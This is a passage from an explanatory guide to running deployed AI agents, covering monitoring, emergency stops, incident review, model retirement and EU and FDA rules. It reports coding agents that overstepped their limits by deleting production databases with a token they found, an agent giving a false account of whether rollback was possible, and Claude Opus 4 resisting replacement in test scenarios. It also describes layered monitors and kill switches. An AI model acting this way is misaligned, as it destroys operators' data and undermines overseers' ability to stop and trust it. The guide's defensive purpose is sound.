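Some researchers expect teams to drift as agents learn from each other. If the policy agent saves a wrong note, the fraud agent may rely on it and save another wrong note. Biswas and colleagues describe a fictional scenario in which support and logistics agents drift in roughly this way. Wang and colleagues cite a description of agents caught in endless loops of self-revision, but this is a failure to stop rather than a lasting change in behaviour.

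Experiments offer some support for parts of the idea. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case in which agents that tried to reach a consensus settled near the midpoint of their estimates. This shows that agents can influence each other within one task, but it doesn't show drift over months. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a longer study, in which Shapira and colleagues (2026) tested autonomous agents in a live laboratory for several weeks and recorded destructive actions. But the researchers were trying to make the agents misbehave, so the results don't show how agents would behave in ordinary use.

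The best field evidence here comes from the long Codex conversations and resumed Claude Code sessions that got worse. Neither involved several agents sharing a memory store, so drift through shared memory remains plausible but poorly measured.

A deployer could measure it by running the usual fixed tests with an empty store as well as with current and old memory. If the traces show which notes an agent read before writing a new one, engineers could also estimate r, the average number of new wrong notes that each wrong note produces before someone removes it. If r stays at 0.5, one wrong note leads to two in total, counting the original, because the sum 1 + r + r² + … equals 1/(1 − r). At 0.9 the total is ten. At 1 or above, the errors keep spreading until someone cleans the store or stops the agents from writing to it.

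## How is a harmful action noticed, stopped and undone?

A sequential test can detect that the refund shop's success rate has fallen from 90% to 87%, but it won't catch one payment of £12,900 to a stranger, because a single payment barely changes that rate. To catch that payment, the shop has to check each action individually, before or after it happens.

A check before the action can prevent the harm, but it delays the action. Ordinary code can compare a refund with the price of the kettle in milliseconds, while employee 27 took more than six minutes to approve one. An alert after the action causes no delay, but someone then has to undo the damage. Later checks can also use more evidence. A single £90 refund looks normal, but twenty to the same account in an hour look like fraud.

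### Ten thousand alerts for 90 real cases

Suppose a large company's agents take a million actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore catches 90 of the 100 harmful actions and raises 9,999 false alarms. The chance that any one alert is real is

P(harmful | alert) = (0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.9%.

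At three minutes per alert, 63 people would spend their whole working day reviewing these alerts, and each would read about 112 to find one real case. A detector that caught every harmful action would raise the share of alerts that are real from 0.9% to only 1.0%, but cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of harmless actions would raise it to 8.3%.

The company can also change what the detector has to examine and what happens to its alerts. The table adds three invented changes, one at a time:

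- A slower automated reviewer examines each alert. It passes on 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones.
- Agents that don't need write access lose it. Only 100,000 actions a day can now change anything, so the detector skips the rest, and half of the harmful actions become impossible.
- A person has to approve the 1,000 riskiest actions, which include 20 of the 50 remaining harmful ones. The approver stops 90% of those.

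| Safeguards | Items people read per day | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector alone | 10,089 | 90 | 10 |
| Second stage added | 581 | 81 | 19 |
| Narrower permissions added | About 90 | About 40 | About 10 |
| Approval rule added | About 1,070 | About 42 | About 8 |

The second stage makes the workload manageable but misses nine more harmful actions. Its 5% figure is probably optimistic, because a harmless action that the detector wrongly flagged is likely to look odd to the reviewer too. Narrower permissions help most, though the calculation treats look-ups as harmless, which is wrong for personal data. The approval rule adds a lot of reading and catches only about two more harmful actions. Its main benefit is that it stops 18 harmful actions before they take effect.

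OpenAI monitors its own research in stages like these. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes detectors that use little computing power to inspect a model's internal activity at every token, and that pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more. By late October, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) listed four automated layers before the human response. The August post estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it covers. It gives no false-alarm rate, so readers can't repeat the calculation above for OpenAI's system.

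The most serious alerts go straight to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The refund shop could sensibly use the same default for a single suspicious refund, because a short delay does the customer little harm. Pausing the whole service at every alert would do much more harm.

### OpenAI's 35 seconds

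In November 2026 OpenAI described Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains that the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue and refuses the request if it may not. The delay comes from a cache of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it.

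The check happens where the model runs, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into their own programs. The system also *fails closed*, meaning that if Control Room breaks down, frontier research jobs get no model output until it recovers.

The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives the times for an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training contacted an outside service. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after 2.5 hours. These times don't show how much of the delay was spent deciding to stop the job and how much was spent stopping it, and a faster halt would shorten only the second part.

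The figure also applies only to research jobs. OpenAI has separate arrangements for the models it serves to customers, so the refund shop can't assume that its own agents would stop within 35 seconds. Stopping the model's output also doesn't cancel a payment request the agent has already sent or end a program it has started.

### Stopping the payment agent

The shop needs its own procedure, which could have five steps:

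1. Halt the model's output. A gateway between the harness and the provider refuses all further model calls from the payment agent and from the coordinator that gives it work. The agents must have no access to this switch.
2. Cancel queued work. Scheduled refunds and automatic retries don't need the model, so they would go ahead without it.
3. Revoke the agent's credentials at the payment company. Deleting the key from the harness isn't enough, because a program that the agent started may hold a copy. Some access tokens also keep working until they expire, which is a good reason to issue tokens that last only minutes.
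4. Stop the sub-agents. The trace lists every agent that the request reached, and each harness can refuse further work under that trace ID. If the parent agent is still running, it may start replacements.
5. Settle half-finished transactions. If the connection broke during a refund, the shop's logs may not show whether the money moved. An employee looks up the payment's unique ID in the payment company's records, then completes or reverses the refund and corrects the order.

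If money is leaving the account, the shop should revoke the agent's credentials first, even though this may leave more transactions half-finished. Each agent needs its own credentials, because revoking a shared key would stop every agent that uses it. The employees who clean up also need their own. The shop can ask another company's agent to cancel its work but can't force it to. An engineer should copy the queue, memory store and logs before anyone restarts the service, because a restart may erase evidence.

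### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was testing the agent, had declared a code freeze. But the freeze was only an instruction to change nothing, and the agent still had permission to alter production data.

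Judging by his posts, Lemkin discovered the loss himself when he returned to the project. The agent told him a rollback was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his later post saying the rollback had worked, although Fortune describes the recovery as manual. As The Stack pointed out, Replit's documentation already said that a rollback included database changes, but that passage was about the development environment, so it did not clearly cover live data.

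Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began to separate development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. It remains unclear why the agent deleted the data. The agent said it had "panicked" at empty query results, but a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what caused its behaviour, and this agent had also been wrong about the rollback.

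PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane's team had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of production data. The deletion took nine seconds, so even stopping the agent after 35 seconds would have been too late.

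Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. The newest backup he could restore was three months old, and on Saturday morning his customers had no booking records for the people arriving to collect cars. He spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

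The two companies disagree about permissions and backups. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be restricted. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, answers that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane also says the deletion destroyed the backups, and Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume does this. Abdelwahab says the backups only looked unavailable and that Railway keeps further copies off-site. The recovery shows that a usable copy existed, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

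### Designing actions that can be undone

Restoring a database, like rolling back a release, does not undo effects elsewhere. After Crane restored the old backup, his newest customers' accounts were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. He expected the clean-up to take weeks.

Backups need separate storage and credentials, so that one mistaken command can't delete the data and every copy. Somebody also has to practise restoring them. At 2,000 requests a day, a system restored from a nightly backup could be missing the records of up to 2,000 requests, compared with about 80 for an hourly backup at average traffic.

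In a *staged write*, the agent prepares a change that takes effect only after a review or a delay. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API that the agent called did not. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. The refund shop could hold each payment for an hour before ordinary code sends it. A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. People soon notice a missing database, but a wrong refund may go unnoticed for weeks.

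When a step can't be reversed, the shop may be able to take a *compensating action*, a new step that offsets the old one. Suppose the agent refunds the wrong customer, cancels her replacement kettle and emails her about it. The shop can ask for the money back, order another kettle and send a correction. Any of these may fail, for example if the kettle is out of stock. Engineers should therefore choose a compensating action for each tool when they add it, and put the steps hardest to reverse last. Some actions, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger, can't be adequately offset.

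A spending limit caps the damage while people react. If the limit is c pounds an hour, the most the shop can lose is roughly

L = c × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃),

where t₁ is the time to notice the problem, t₂ the time to decide and t₃ the time to stop the agent. At £2,000 an hour, a delay as long as the one in OpenAI's September case (about 2.8 hours) could cost £5,600. A 35-second halt accounts for about £19, so the shop would gain far more by noticing and deciding sooner.

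The payment company or the gateway has to enforce such a limit. PocketOS had rules in its project settings. The agent also quoted Cursor's system prompt as prohibiting destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that prompts are only advice and wants confirmation steps that an agent can't complete by itself.

### Reviewing an incident

Reviewers start by building a timeline from the traces and the records of outside systems. The agent's own account can suggest where to look, but it is poor evidence of what happened. Reviewers then ask which changes would have prevented or reduced the harm. For PocketOS, the published accounts suggest the following changes.

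| Part | Contribution | Possible fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment | Test how often it verifies before deleting |
| Harness | Let the command run without approval | Require approval for deletions |
| Permissions | Token covered the whole account; API deleted at once | Token for one project and environment; 48-hour delay |
| People | Stored a powerful token in a file; had no recent backup elsewhere | Audit tokens; practise restoring off-site backups |

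Naming a single root cause would be misleading because several of these fixes would each have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse. The permission fixes are the most dependable because they work whichever model the agent uses. For the "people" row, reviewers should ask why each decision seemed reasonable at the time. Crane says his team would never have stored the token if they had known what it could do, and Railway's designers share responsibility for the team's not knowing.

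Reviewers also have to read what the agent read before they blame the model, because an attacker may have planted instructions there. Wang and colleagues link such attacks to *excessive agency*, in which an agent has more autonomy or access than its task needs, so that an ordinary error can do serious damage.

Findings from an incident should change how the team tests and monitors the agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures by a long-running model that the company's existing tests had not covered. The company paused internal access, built new tests from the failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. It also gave users more control before it restored limited access.

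A company has to decide what to publish about an incident, apart from any legal duty to report it. At OpenAI, any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and an internal safety group settles disagreements, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI also investigates safeguard failures that caused no harm. The refund shop could likewise investigate the refunds that employee 27 rejects, since each may reveal a fault in the payment agent before the fault costs any money.

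## How are models, tools and agents retired?

*Retirement* means permanently withdrawing a model, tool or agent from use. Unlike an emergency stop, it usually has a date that people can plan around. The shop sets that date for its own agents, and the provider sets it for the models they run on.

### From active to retired

Anthropic divides a model's life into four stages, and OpenAI uses three. At Anthropic, an *active* model has full support, and a *legacy* model gets no more updates. A *deprecated* model still works, but Anthropic no longer recommends it, names a replacement and sets a retirement date. Requests to a *retired* model fail.

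| What a customer can do | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the model, with no retirement announced | Active or legacy | Active |
| Use the model until it retires | Deprecated | Deprecated |
| Nothing, because requests fail | Retired | Shutdown |
| Minimum notice | 60 days | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews |

Other companies use the same words differently. Microsoft calls a model on its Foundry platform "Deprecated" when only existing customers can still use it. Foundry's API gives such a model the status "Deprecating" and uses "Deprecated" for models that have already been retired. A script that checks the API for "Deprecated" would therefore raise an alarm only after requests had begun to fail.

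Notice periods vary in practice. In 2025 Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but since December 2025 it has given 60 to 62 days each time. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, without giving a reason in its list of retirements.

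Announcements can also be confusing. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice* (2026), developers discuss an OpenAI email from April that listed dozens of models. The email named the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the snapshot behind it, so readers had to guess whether both would be retired. A speech model disappeared from OpenAI's online list and later came back. Checking shutdown dates with a scheduled script is more dependable than relying on someone to read the emails. OpenAI's API returns a shutdown date for each model that has one, and the shop can compare those dates with its release manifests every night.

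### Sixty-one days to replace Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire the model on 30 November and recommended Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Since the retirement date, the Claude API has returned a "not found" error for both of the old model's names, the one that includes a date and the one that doesn't.

Few customers could have tested the replacement, Sonnet 5.5, before the notice arrived, because it had probably been released only two days earlier. Anthropic promises not to retire Sonnet 5.5 before 28 September 2027, and for its recent models these dates seem to fall a year after release.

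Suppose the agent that checks refund claims for fraud ran on Sonnet 4.5. The shop's staged rollout takes at least 17 days, and the engineers want two more weeks when they can still go back to the old release. Working backwards from 30 November gives this schedule.

| Dates | Work |
| --- | --- |
| 30 September – 7 October | Find every use of Sonnet 4.5 |
| 8–14 October | Run the regression set on Sonnet 4.5 and save the full results |
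| 15–29 October | Adapt the prompt and harness; test the replacement |
| 30 October – 15 November | Release to a growing share of customers |
| 16–29 November | Run everything on the new release; keep the old one ready |

The shop therefore has only 30 days before the new version starts serving customers. Anthropic's console can export usage by API key and model, which makes most of the first step easy. The export won't show a backup model that the harness calls only during an outage, because that model has had no traffic. If the backup was also Sonnet 4.5, the shop would discover the problem during its next outage. Engineers should also look for graders that run on the old model, and switch them at a different time from the agent so that they can measure the effect of each change separately.

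The second step is impossible after the deadline because the old model can no longer be run. The third may involve changing code as well as prompts. For example, a harness that set a low temperature for Sonnet 4.5 would get an error if it sent the same setting to Sonnet 5.5. The old release stops working on 30 November, so the shop also needs to choose and test a different fallback for use from then on.

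This work recurs often. Anthropic issued five rounds of retirement notices in 2026. Under the latest, users of Claude Opus 4.5 have from 23 November to 22 January to switch models, when many retailers avoid changing their software.

### Retirement dates differ between hosts

Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to the platforms it operates. Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from many companies, sets its own dates. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on 20 April 2026, while Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives later end dates for some regions, with 13 November for Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, among others, and 27 November for central Canada. AWS promises at least six months between the start of its "Legacy" stage and the end date, but in those three Asian regions the stage began only 34 days before the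 end date.

Sonnet 4.5 remains on Bedrock until 8 April 2027, 129 days after Anthropic's retirement date. A deployer that missed that date may not be able to move there, because AWS closed the model to new customers on 8 October, eight days after Anthropic's notice. Existing customers may lose access if they don't use the model for 15 days, so it makes a poor emergency backup. They should also expect higher prices from 8 January. Bedrock's filters and serving software differ from Anthropic's, so the move needs its own tests.

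A host can also retire a model before its developer does. Microsoft scheduled GPT-4.1 to end on Foundry on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's own date. Notice periods also differ between hosts. Databricks gives 30 or 90 days. For models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets the period at six months for most models and 45 days for the rest.

### Automatic replacement

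When a model reaches its end date on Bedrock, requests to it fail until the customer switches to another. Some hosts send the requests to a newer model instead. Groq does this for old Llama names, according to Abraham and Bucknall. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired two GPT-4o snapshots and automatically moved standard deployments from them to GPT-5.1, so customers who had done nothing got a new generation of model that they hadn't tested.

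Customers couldn't test GPT-5.1 in that type of deployment before the upgrade, because it wasn't available there in any region. Microsoft usually offers the replacement model through its global service about 90 days ahead, so customers could at least have tried it that way.

Microsoft lets customers with standard deployments choose among three settings: upgrade when a new default version appears, upgrade when the current version retires, or never upgrade automatically. With the last setting, the deployment stops working on the retirement date. That is probably the safest choice for the fraud agent, because staff would see the errors within minutes and could check claims by hand, whereas a new model that flagged the wrong customers might run for weeks before anyone noticed. An agent that only summarises meetings could reasonably upgrade automatically.

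Replacing a model may also require changes to the harness. For example, *Action Required*, a notice on the forum of the agent-software company Kore.ai, tells customers moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 to rename the setting that limits answer length.

### Fine-tuned models and hosted tools

OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model together with its base model. In *Deprecation notice*, one developer objected that many people had spent disproportionate amounts of time adapting the models they were about to lose. Microsoft, by contrast, plans to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 running until 14 October 2027, a year after the base model's planned retirement.

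Retraining on a newer OpenAI model may not be possible. In July 2026 a developer in the same thread listed the chat models that would outlast the shutdowns announced by then. Only four supported fine-tuning: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions. OpenAI has since announced that it will stop accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027 and shut down all four models on 14 January. Deployers who kept copies of their training examples can use them to fine-tune an open-weight model or to write prompts and tests for a newer model.

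Providers retire tools as well. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI gave developers until 30 November 2026 to stop using its store for reusable prompts, its evaluation platform and its Agent Builder. Teams that kept prompts and test results there had to export them or lose the record of which prompt an old release had used.

When an outside tool disappears, the agent may keep working without it. If the courier closed its tracking service, the fraud agent might judge claims without delivery data and still sound confident. The shop should remove the tool from the agent's list and test what the agent does without it.

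### Retiring an agent

Suppose the shop replaces its fraud agent with a check run by the payment company. Switching off the model is a small part of the job, because the shop also has to deal with the agent's credentials, scheduled work and memory store, and with the other agents that call it. The shop could do this in six steps.

1. Find what depends on it. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the services company Concentrix recommends auditing the last 60 days of activity, including how people and other agents start the agent. That would miss a quarterly report, so engineers should also search code and schedules for the agent's name. Australian Government's *Statement 40*, part of a technical standard for public agencies, adds that agencies should tell affected people about the date, the reasons and the alternatives.
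2. Stop new work. Engineers cancel scheduled jobs, redirect the coordinator to the new check and let open cases finish. Bourgault advises deactivating the agent before deleting anything, and archiving its prompts so that the team can bring it back quickly.
3. Revoke its access. The shop cancels the agent's keys on each outside platform, then its access tokens and any setting that makes one platform trust another's logins.
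4. Transfer or delete its memory. A customer's new address belongs in the customer database. A note that "customers from this postcode often lie" shouldn't pass to another agent, and somebody has to read the notes to tell the two apart.
5. Keep the logs. The shop moves traces, manifests and approvals to a store that doesn't depend on the agent's account, and applies its normal deletion dates.
6. Confirm that nothing still calls it. NHIMG, a commercial training group, advises checking that no call succeeds, no alternative credential works and no other program is repeating the agent's tasks. The shop could leave the old address in place for three months, refuse every request and record who sent it.

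In an emergency, the third step may have to come first.

Steps four and five can conflict. Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight told IT Brew that a team removes an agent's artefacts almost to the point where "the agent never existed". The Australian Government's *Statement 41* requires agencies to preserve compliance records for future audits, while its addendum for agents, *Decommission*, requires them to remove or repurpose each agent's logs. An agency can satisfy both by moving the records it must keep out of the agent's systems before clearing them.

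### Abandoned agents

Many agents probably never go through such a process. According to the security company Token Security, 65.4% of deployed agentic chatbots had never been used but still had working credentials (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026). *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes similar findings from another vendor, Arrakis, which warns that outsiders might be able to trigger dormant agents. Both vendors have a commercial interest in the problem, and their samples may not represent companies in general. Token Security's figure also concerns agents that nobody ever used, many of which may have been experiments, so it doesn't show how often companies forget agents that once did real work.

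A 2026 breach gives firmer evidence of the danger. In June 2025, Context AI launched a consumer product whose agents could act in users' other applications. The company's *Security Update* (2026) reports that it found an intruder in its cloud systems in March 2026, hired investigators and closed the servers, which ended the product. It learned only in April that the intruder had probably also stolen some users' access tokens before the closure.

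One token belonged to an employee of the web-hosting company Vercel, who had signed up for the product with a work account and granted it full permissions. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, reached Vercel's internal systems and read some customers' stored settings, which can include passwords and keys for other services. Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects or accounts would not be enough, because stolen secrets might still give access to their production systems.

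The theft came before the shutdown, so this wasn't a forgotten agent. Neither company said in its statement when the attacker used the token, so revoking every token at the closure might have been too late. But the case shows why switching off an agent's servers isn't enough, because the permission was stored at Google and could remain valid after the product closed.

### What investigators lose

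Retiring a model also removes a way to investigate its past decisions. Suppose a customer claims in May 2027 that the fraud agent flagged her the previous November because of her foreign name. The traces record what the agent read and wrote, but to test her claim, an investigator would have to run the same case on Sonnet 4.5 many times under different names. By then, Sonnet 4.5 will no longer be available through Anthropic's API or Bedrock. A test on Sonnet 5.5 would not reliably show how the older model behaved.

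Researchers have the same problem when they want to compare generations of models. Abraham and Bucknall treat a published safety evaluation as impossible to link to a live system if customers can no longer use the version it describes.

Keeping every model in service would solve this, but it would be expensive. Anthropic says the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Old models may also lack protections that newer ones have. A provider could instead withdraw a model from general use and let investigators apply for access. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and Replicate lets users call old versions of the models it hosts. A deployer without such an arrangement can run the tests most likely to be needed later, including the one with different names, before the model is retired.

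### Weight preservation and Claude Opus 3

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise does not include public access, though Anthropic hopes to offer that again someday. The weights alone would not restore the old service's filters and serving software.

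Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement, record any preferences about future models, and keep the transcripts with a report on the model's deployment. It did not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were broadly neutral about its retirement. They included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models, and Anthropic acted on both.

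Anthropic gives four reasons. Some users value a specific model, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Retirement may also create a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but turned to harmful ones when the scenario left no alternative. The last reason, which the company calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

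Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users of its chat service can still use the model, and that developers can request API access. When the model expressed interest in sharing its "musings", Anthropic suggested a blog. Staff review its essays and post them unedited. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users were fond of it, and has not promised the same for other models.

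A sceptic about model welfare could object that an interview measures very little, because a model trained on human writing will produce plausible reflections on retirement whether or not it has preferences. The sceptic could add that a company-run blog may encourage users to see a person behind the text. Anthropic accepts part of this objection, saying that a model's answers can depend on the context and on how far the model trusts the company.

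Someone who takes model welfare seriously could make the opposite complaint, that Anthropic itself decides when to retire a model, conducts the interview and judges which requests are cheap enough to grant. If models do have interests, storing a model's weights protects them only weakly, and keeping one popular model available does nothing for the others.

If models resist replacement less when told that their weights will be preserved, the promise to preserve them is useful for safety even if models have no experiences. Researchers could test this by running the same replacement scenarios with and without a description of the commitments. Neither of Anthropic's two announcements reports such an experiment.

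## What do laws and standards require once a system is in use?

Few laws require the refund shop to log, monitor or retest its agents, so it can largely decide how thoroughly to do so. It would have far more duties if the same agents decided who could buy an oven in instalments. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and most of its rules for systems in operation cover the uses it classes as *high-risk*. The Act also applies to companies outside the Union if their systems' output is used inside it.

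Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A shop that builds its own agent on one of Anthropic's models is therefore both the *system provider* and the deployer, while Anthropic is only the *model provider*.

### High-risk systems after release

The main duties are below. Readers can check most of the wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes marked.

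| Duty | Who has it | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | System provider | A system that can record relevant events throughout its life |
| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | System provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | At least six months, unless another law sets a different period |
| Monitoring in use (Article 26) | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use; if the system may present a risk, stop using it and notify the system provider and the authority |
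| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | System provider | Follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | System provider, which the deployer must tell immediately | Report to the authority within 15 days, or sooner for deaths (10 days) and serious disruption of critical infrastructure (2 days) |

Article 12 gives the purposes a log must serve, but lists what it must contain only for some biometric systems. One purpose is to identify situations that may lead to a "substantial modification" of the system. A log that left out the release manifest's identifier would probably serve that purpose badly.

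Six months may be too short for complaints that arrive late. By contrast, Article 18 requires the system provider to keep its technical documentation available for ten years.

A *serious incident* is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A single payment to the wrong person would rarely qualify, but a credit agent that rejected people because of their foreign names probably would. Nobody can report that pattern until someone discovers it, and no single trace would reveal it.

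Under Article 73, the system provider must also inform the authority before altering the system during its investigation in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers should still be able to stop the agent and copy its memory store before then, but clearing the store might break this rule.

Article 25 of the Act gives system providers some help with components they don't control. A company that supplies a model or tool for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system provider on what information and technical access it will give. Under the July amendments, a breach of this duty can lead to a fine. The article doesn't mention notice of model updates, but a system provider could reasonably ask for it in the contract.

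### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone its high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

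The postponement covers the articles on logs and deployers but not Articles 72 and 73, which have formally applied since 2 August 2026. They cover almost no systems yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed. A system launched before the new date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

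An early launch may not exempt an agent for long. Anthropic seems to guarantee that its recent models will stay available for only about a year, so a credit agent launched in November 2027 might need a new model by late 2028. If replacing the model counts as a significant design change, the agent would lose its exemption then.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation up to date and give information to companies that build on their models. Providers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

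### Ordinary customer-service agents

Annex III covers hiring, education, credit scoring and access to public benefits, among other uses. It doesn't mention refunds, so none of the duties in the table apply to an ordinary customer-service agent. The shop's fraud agent is probably outside Annex III too, because it doesn't assess anyone's credit and the entry on credit scoring makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, though the law firm DLA Piper (2026) asks how far that exception goes.

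A new use can change this even if the code stays the same. If the policy agent began judging which customers could afford instalments, it would be assessing creditworthiness. If the shop had a model read its traces to rate employee 27's performance, the entry on managing workers would probably apply.

The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, so the shop couldn't avoid the rules by dividing a credit decision among five agents. DLA Piper adds that a company that markets a general-purpose system for uses such as recruitment may not avoid high-risk classification just by excluding those uses in its terms of service.

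Article 50's transparency rule applies even to low-risk agents. It requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the postponement doesn't cover this duty.

### Substantial modification

The Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change after release that the system provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A system changed in this way needs a new conformity assessment, which the system provider carries out itself for most Annex III uses. If another company made the change, that company becomes the system provider and takes on the provider's duties.

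None of this applies to refunds. But suppose the shop adds a credit agent that recommends which customers may pay in instalments, and an employee makes each decision.

A new prompt may or may not matter legally. Asking the agent to write shorter explanations probably wouldn't, but telling it to consider a customer's postcode could make its recommendations less accurate or more biased, which would affect compliance. Both edits change one line and produce a new hash, so the shop can tell which one affects compliance only by testing the agent's output.

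A new model is more likely to count. The system provider has to state the agent's accuracy in the instructions for use, and a different model will probably have different accuracy and weaknesses. If the original assessment described how the shop would test and adopt a successor, the shop could argue that it had planned the change. If the assessment named one snapshot and didn't cover replacing it, the shop might have to repeat the assessment within the 60 days or so of notice that Anthropic gives before retiring a model.

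A tool that lets the agent pay out loans is the clearest case. The employee no longer makes the decision, so the original human oversight no longer works. An attacker who misled the agent could now take money. The agent's purpose has arguably changed too, from advising on loans to issuing them.

A silent update is harder to classify. The definition doesn't say who has to make the change, so a model provider could in principle substantially modify the shop's system without either company realising it. The Commission treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a model provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used for the original training. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning. A new prompt, filter or payment tool uses no training computation, so it could never reach the threshold, however much it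 changed the agent's behaviour.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get approval for some changes before they make them. Congress authorised these *predetermined change control plans* in December 2022, and the FDA finalised guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices two years later. The maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device. It has three parts:

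1. A description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the FDA to assess.
2. A protocol for making each one, which covers the data, any retraining, the tests and pass marks, and how the update will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

For example, the maker of software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it every year on scans from new hospitals. The plan could require each new version to find at least as many strokes as the old one on a reserved test set, without raising more false alarms. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another FDA review; otherwise the maker keeps the old one. A change outside the plan may need a new application, and the plan can't be used to give the device a new intended use. The guidance is not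 binding, but the maker has to follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it.

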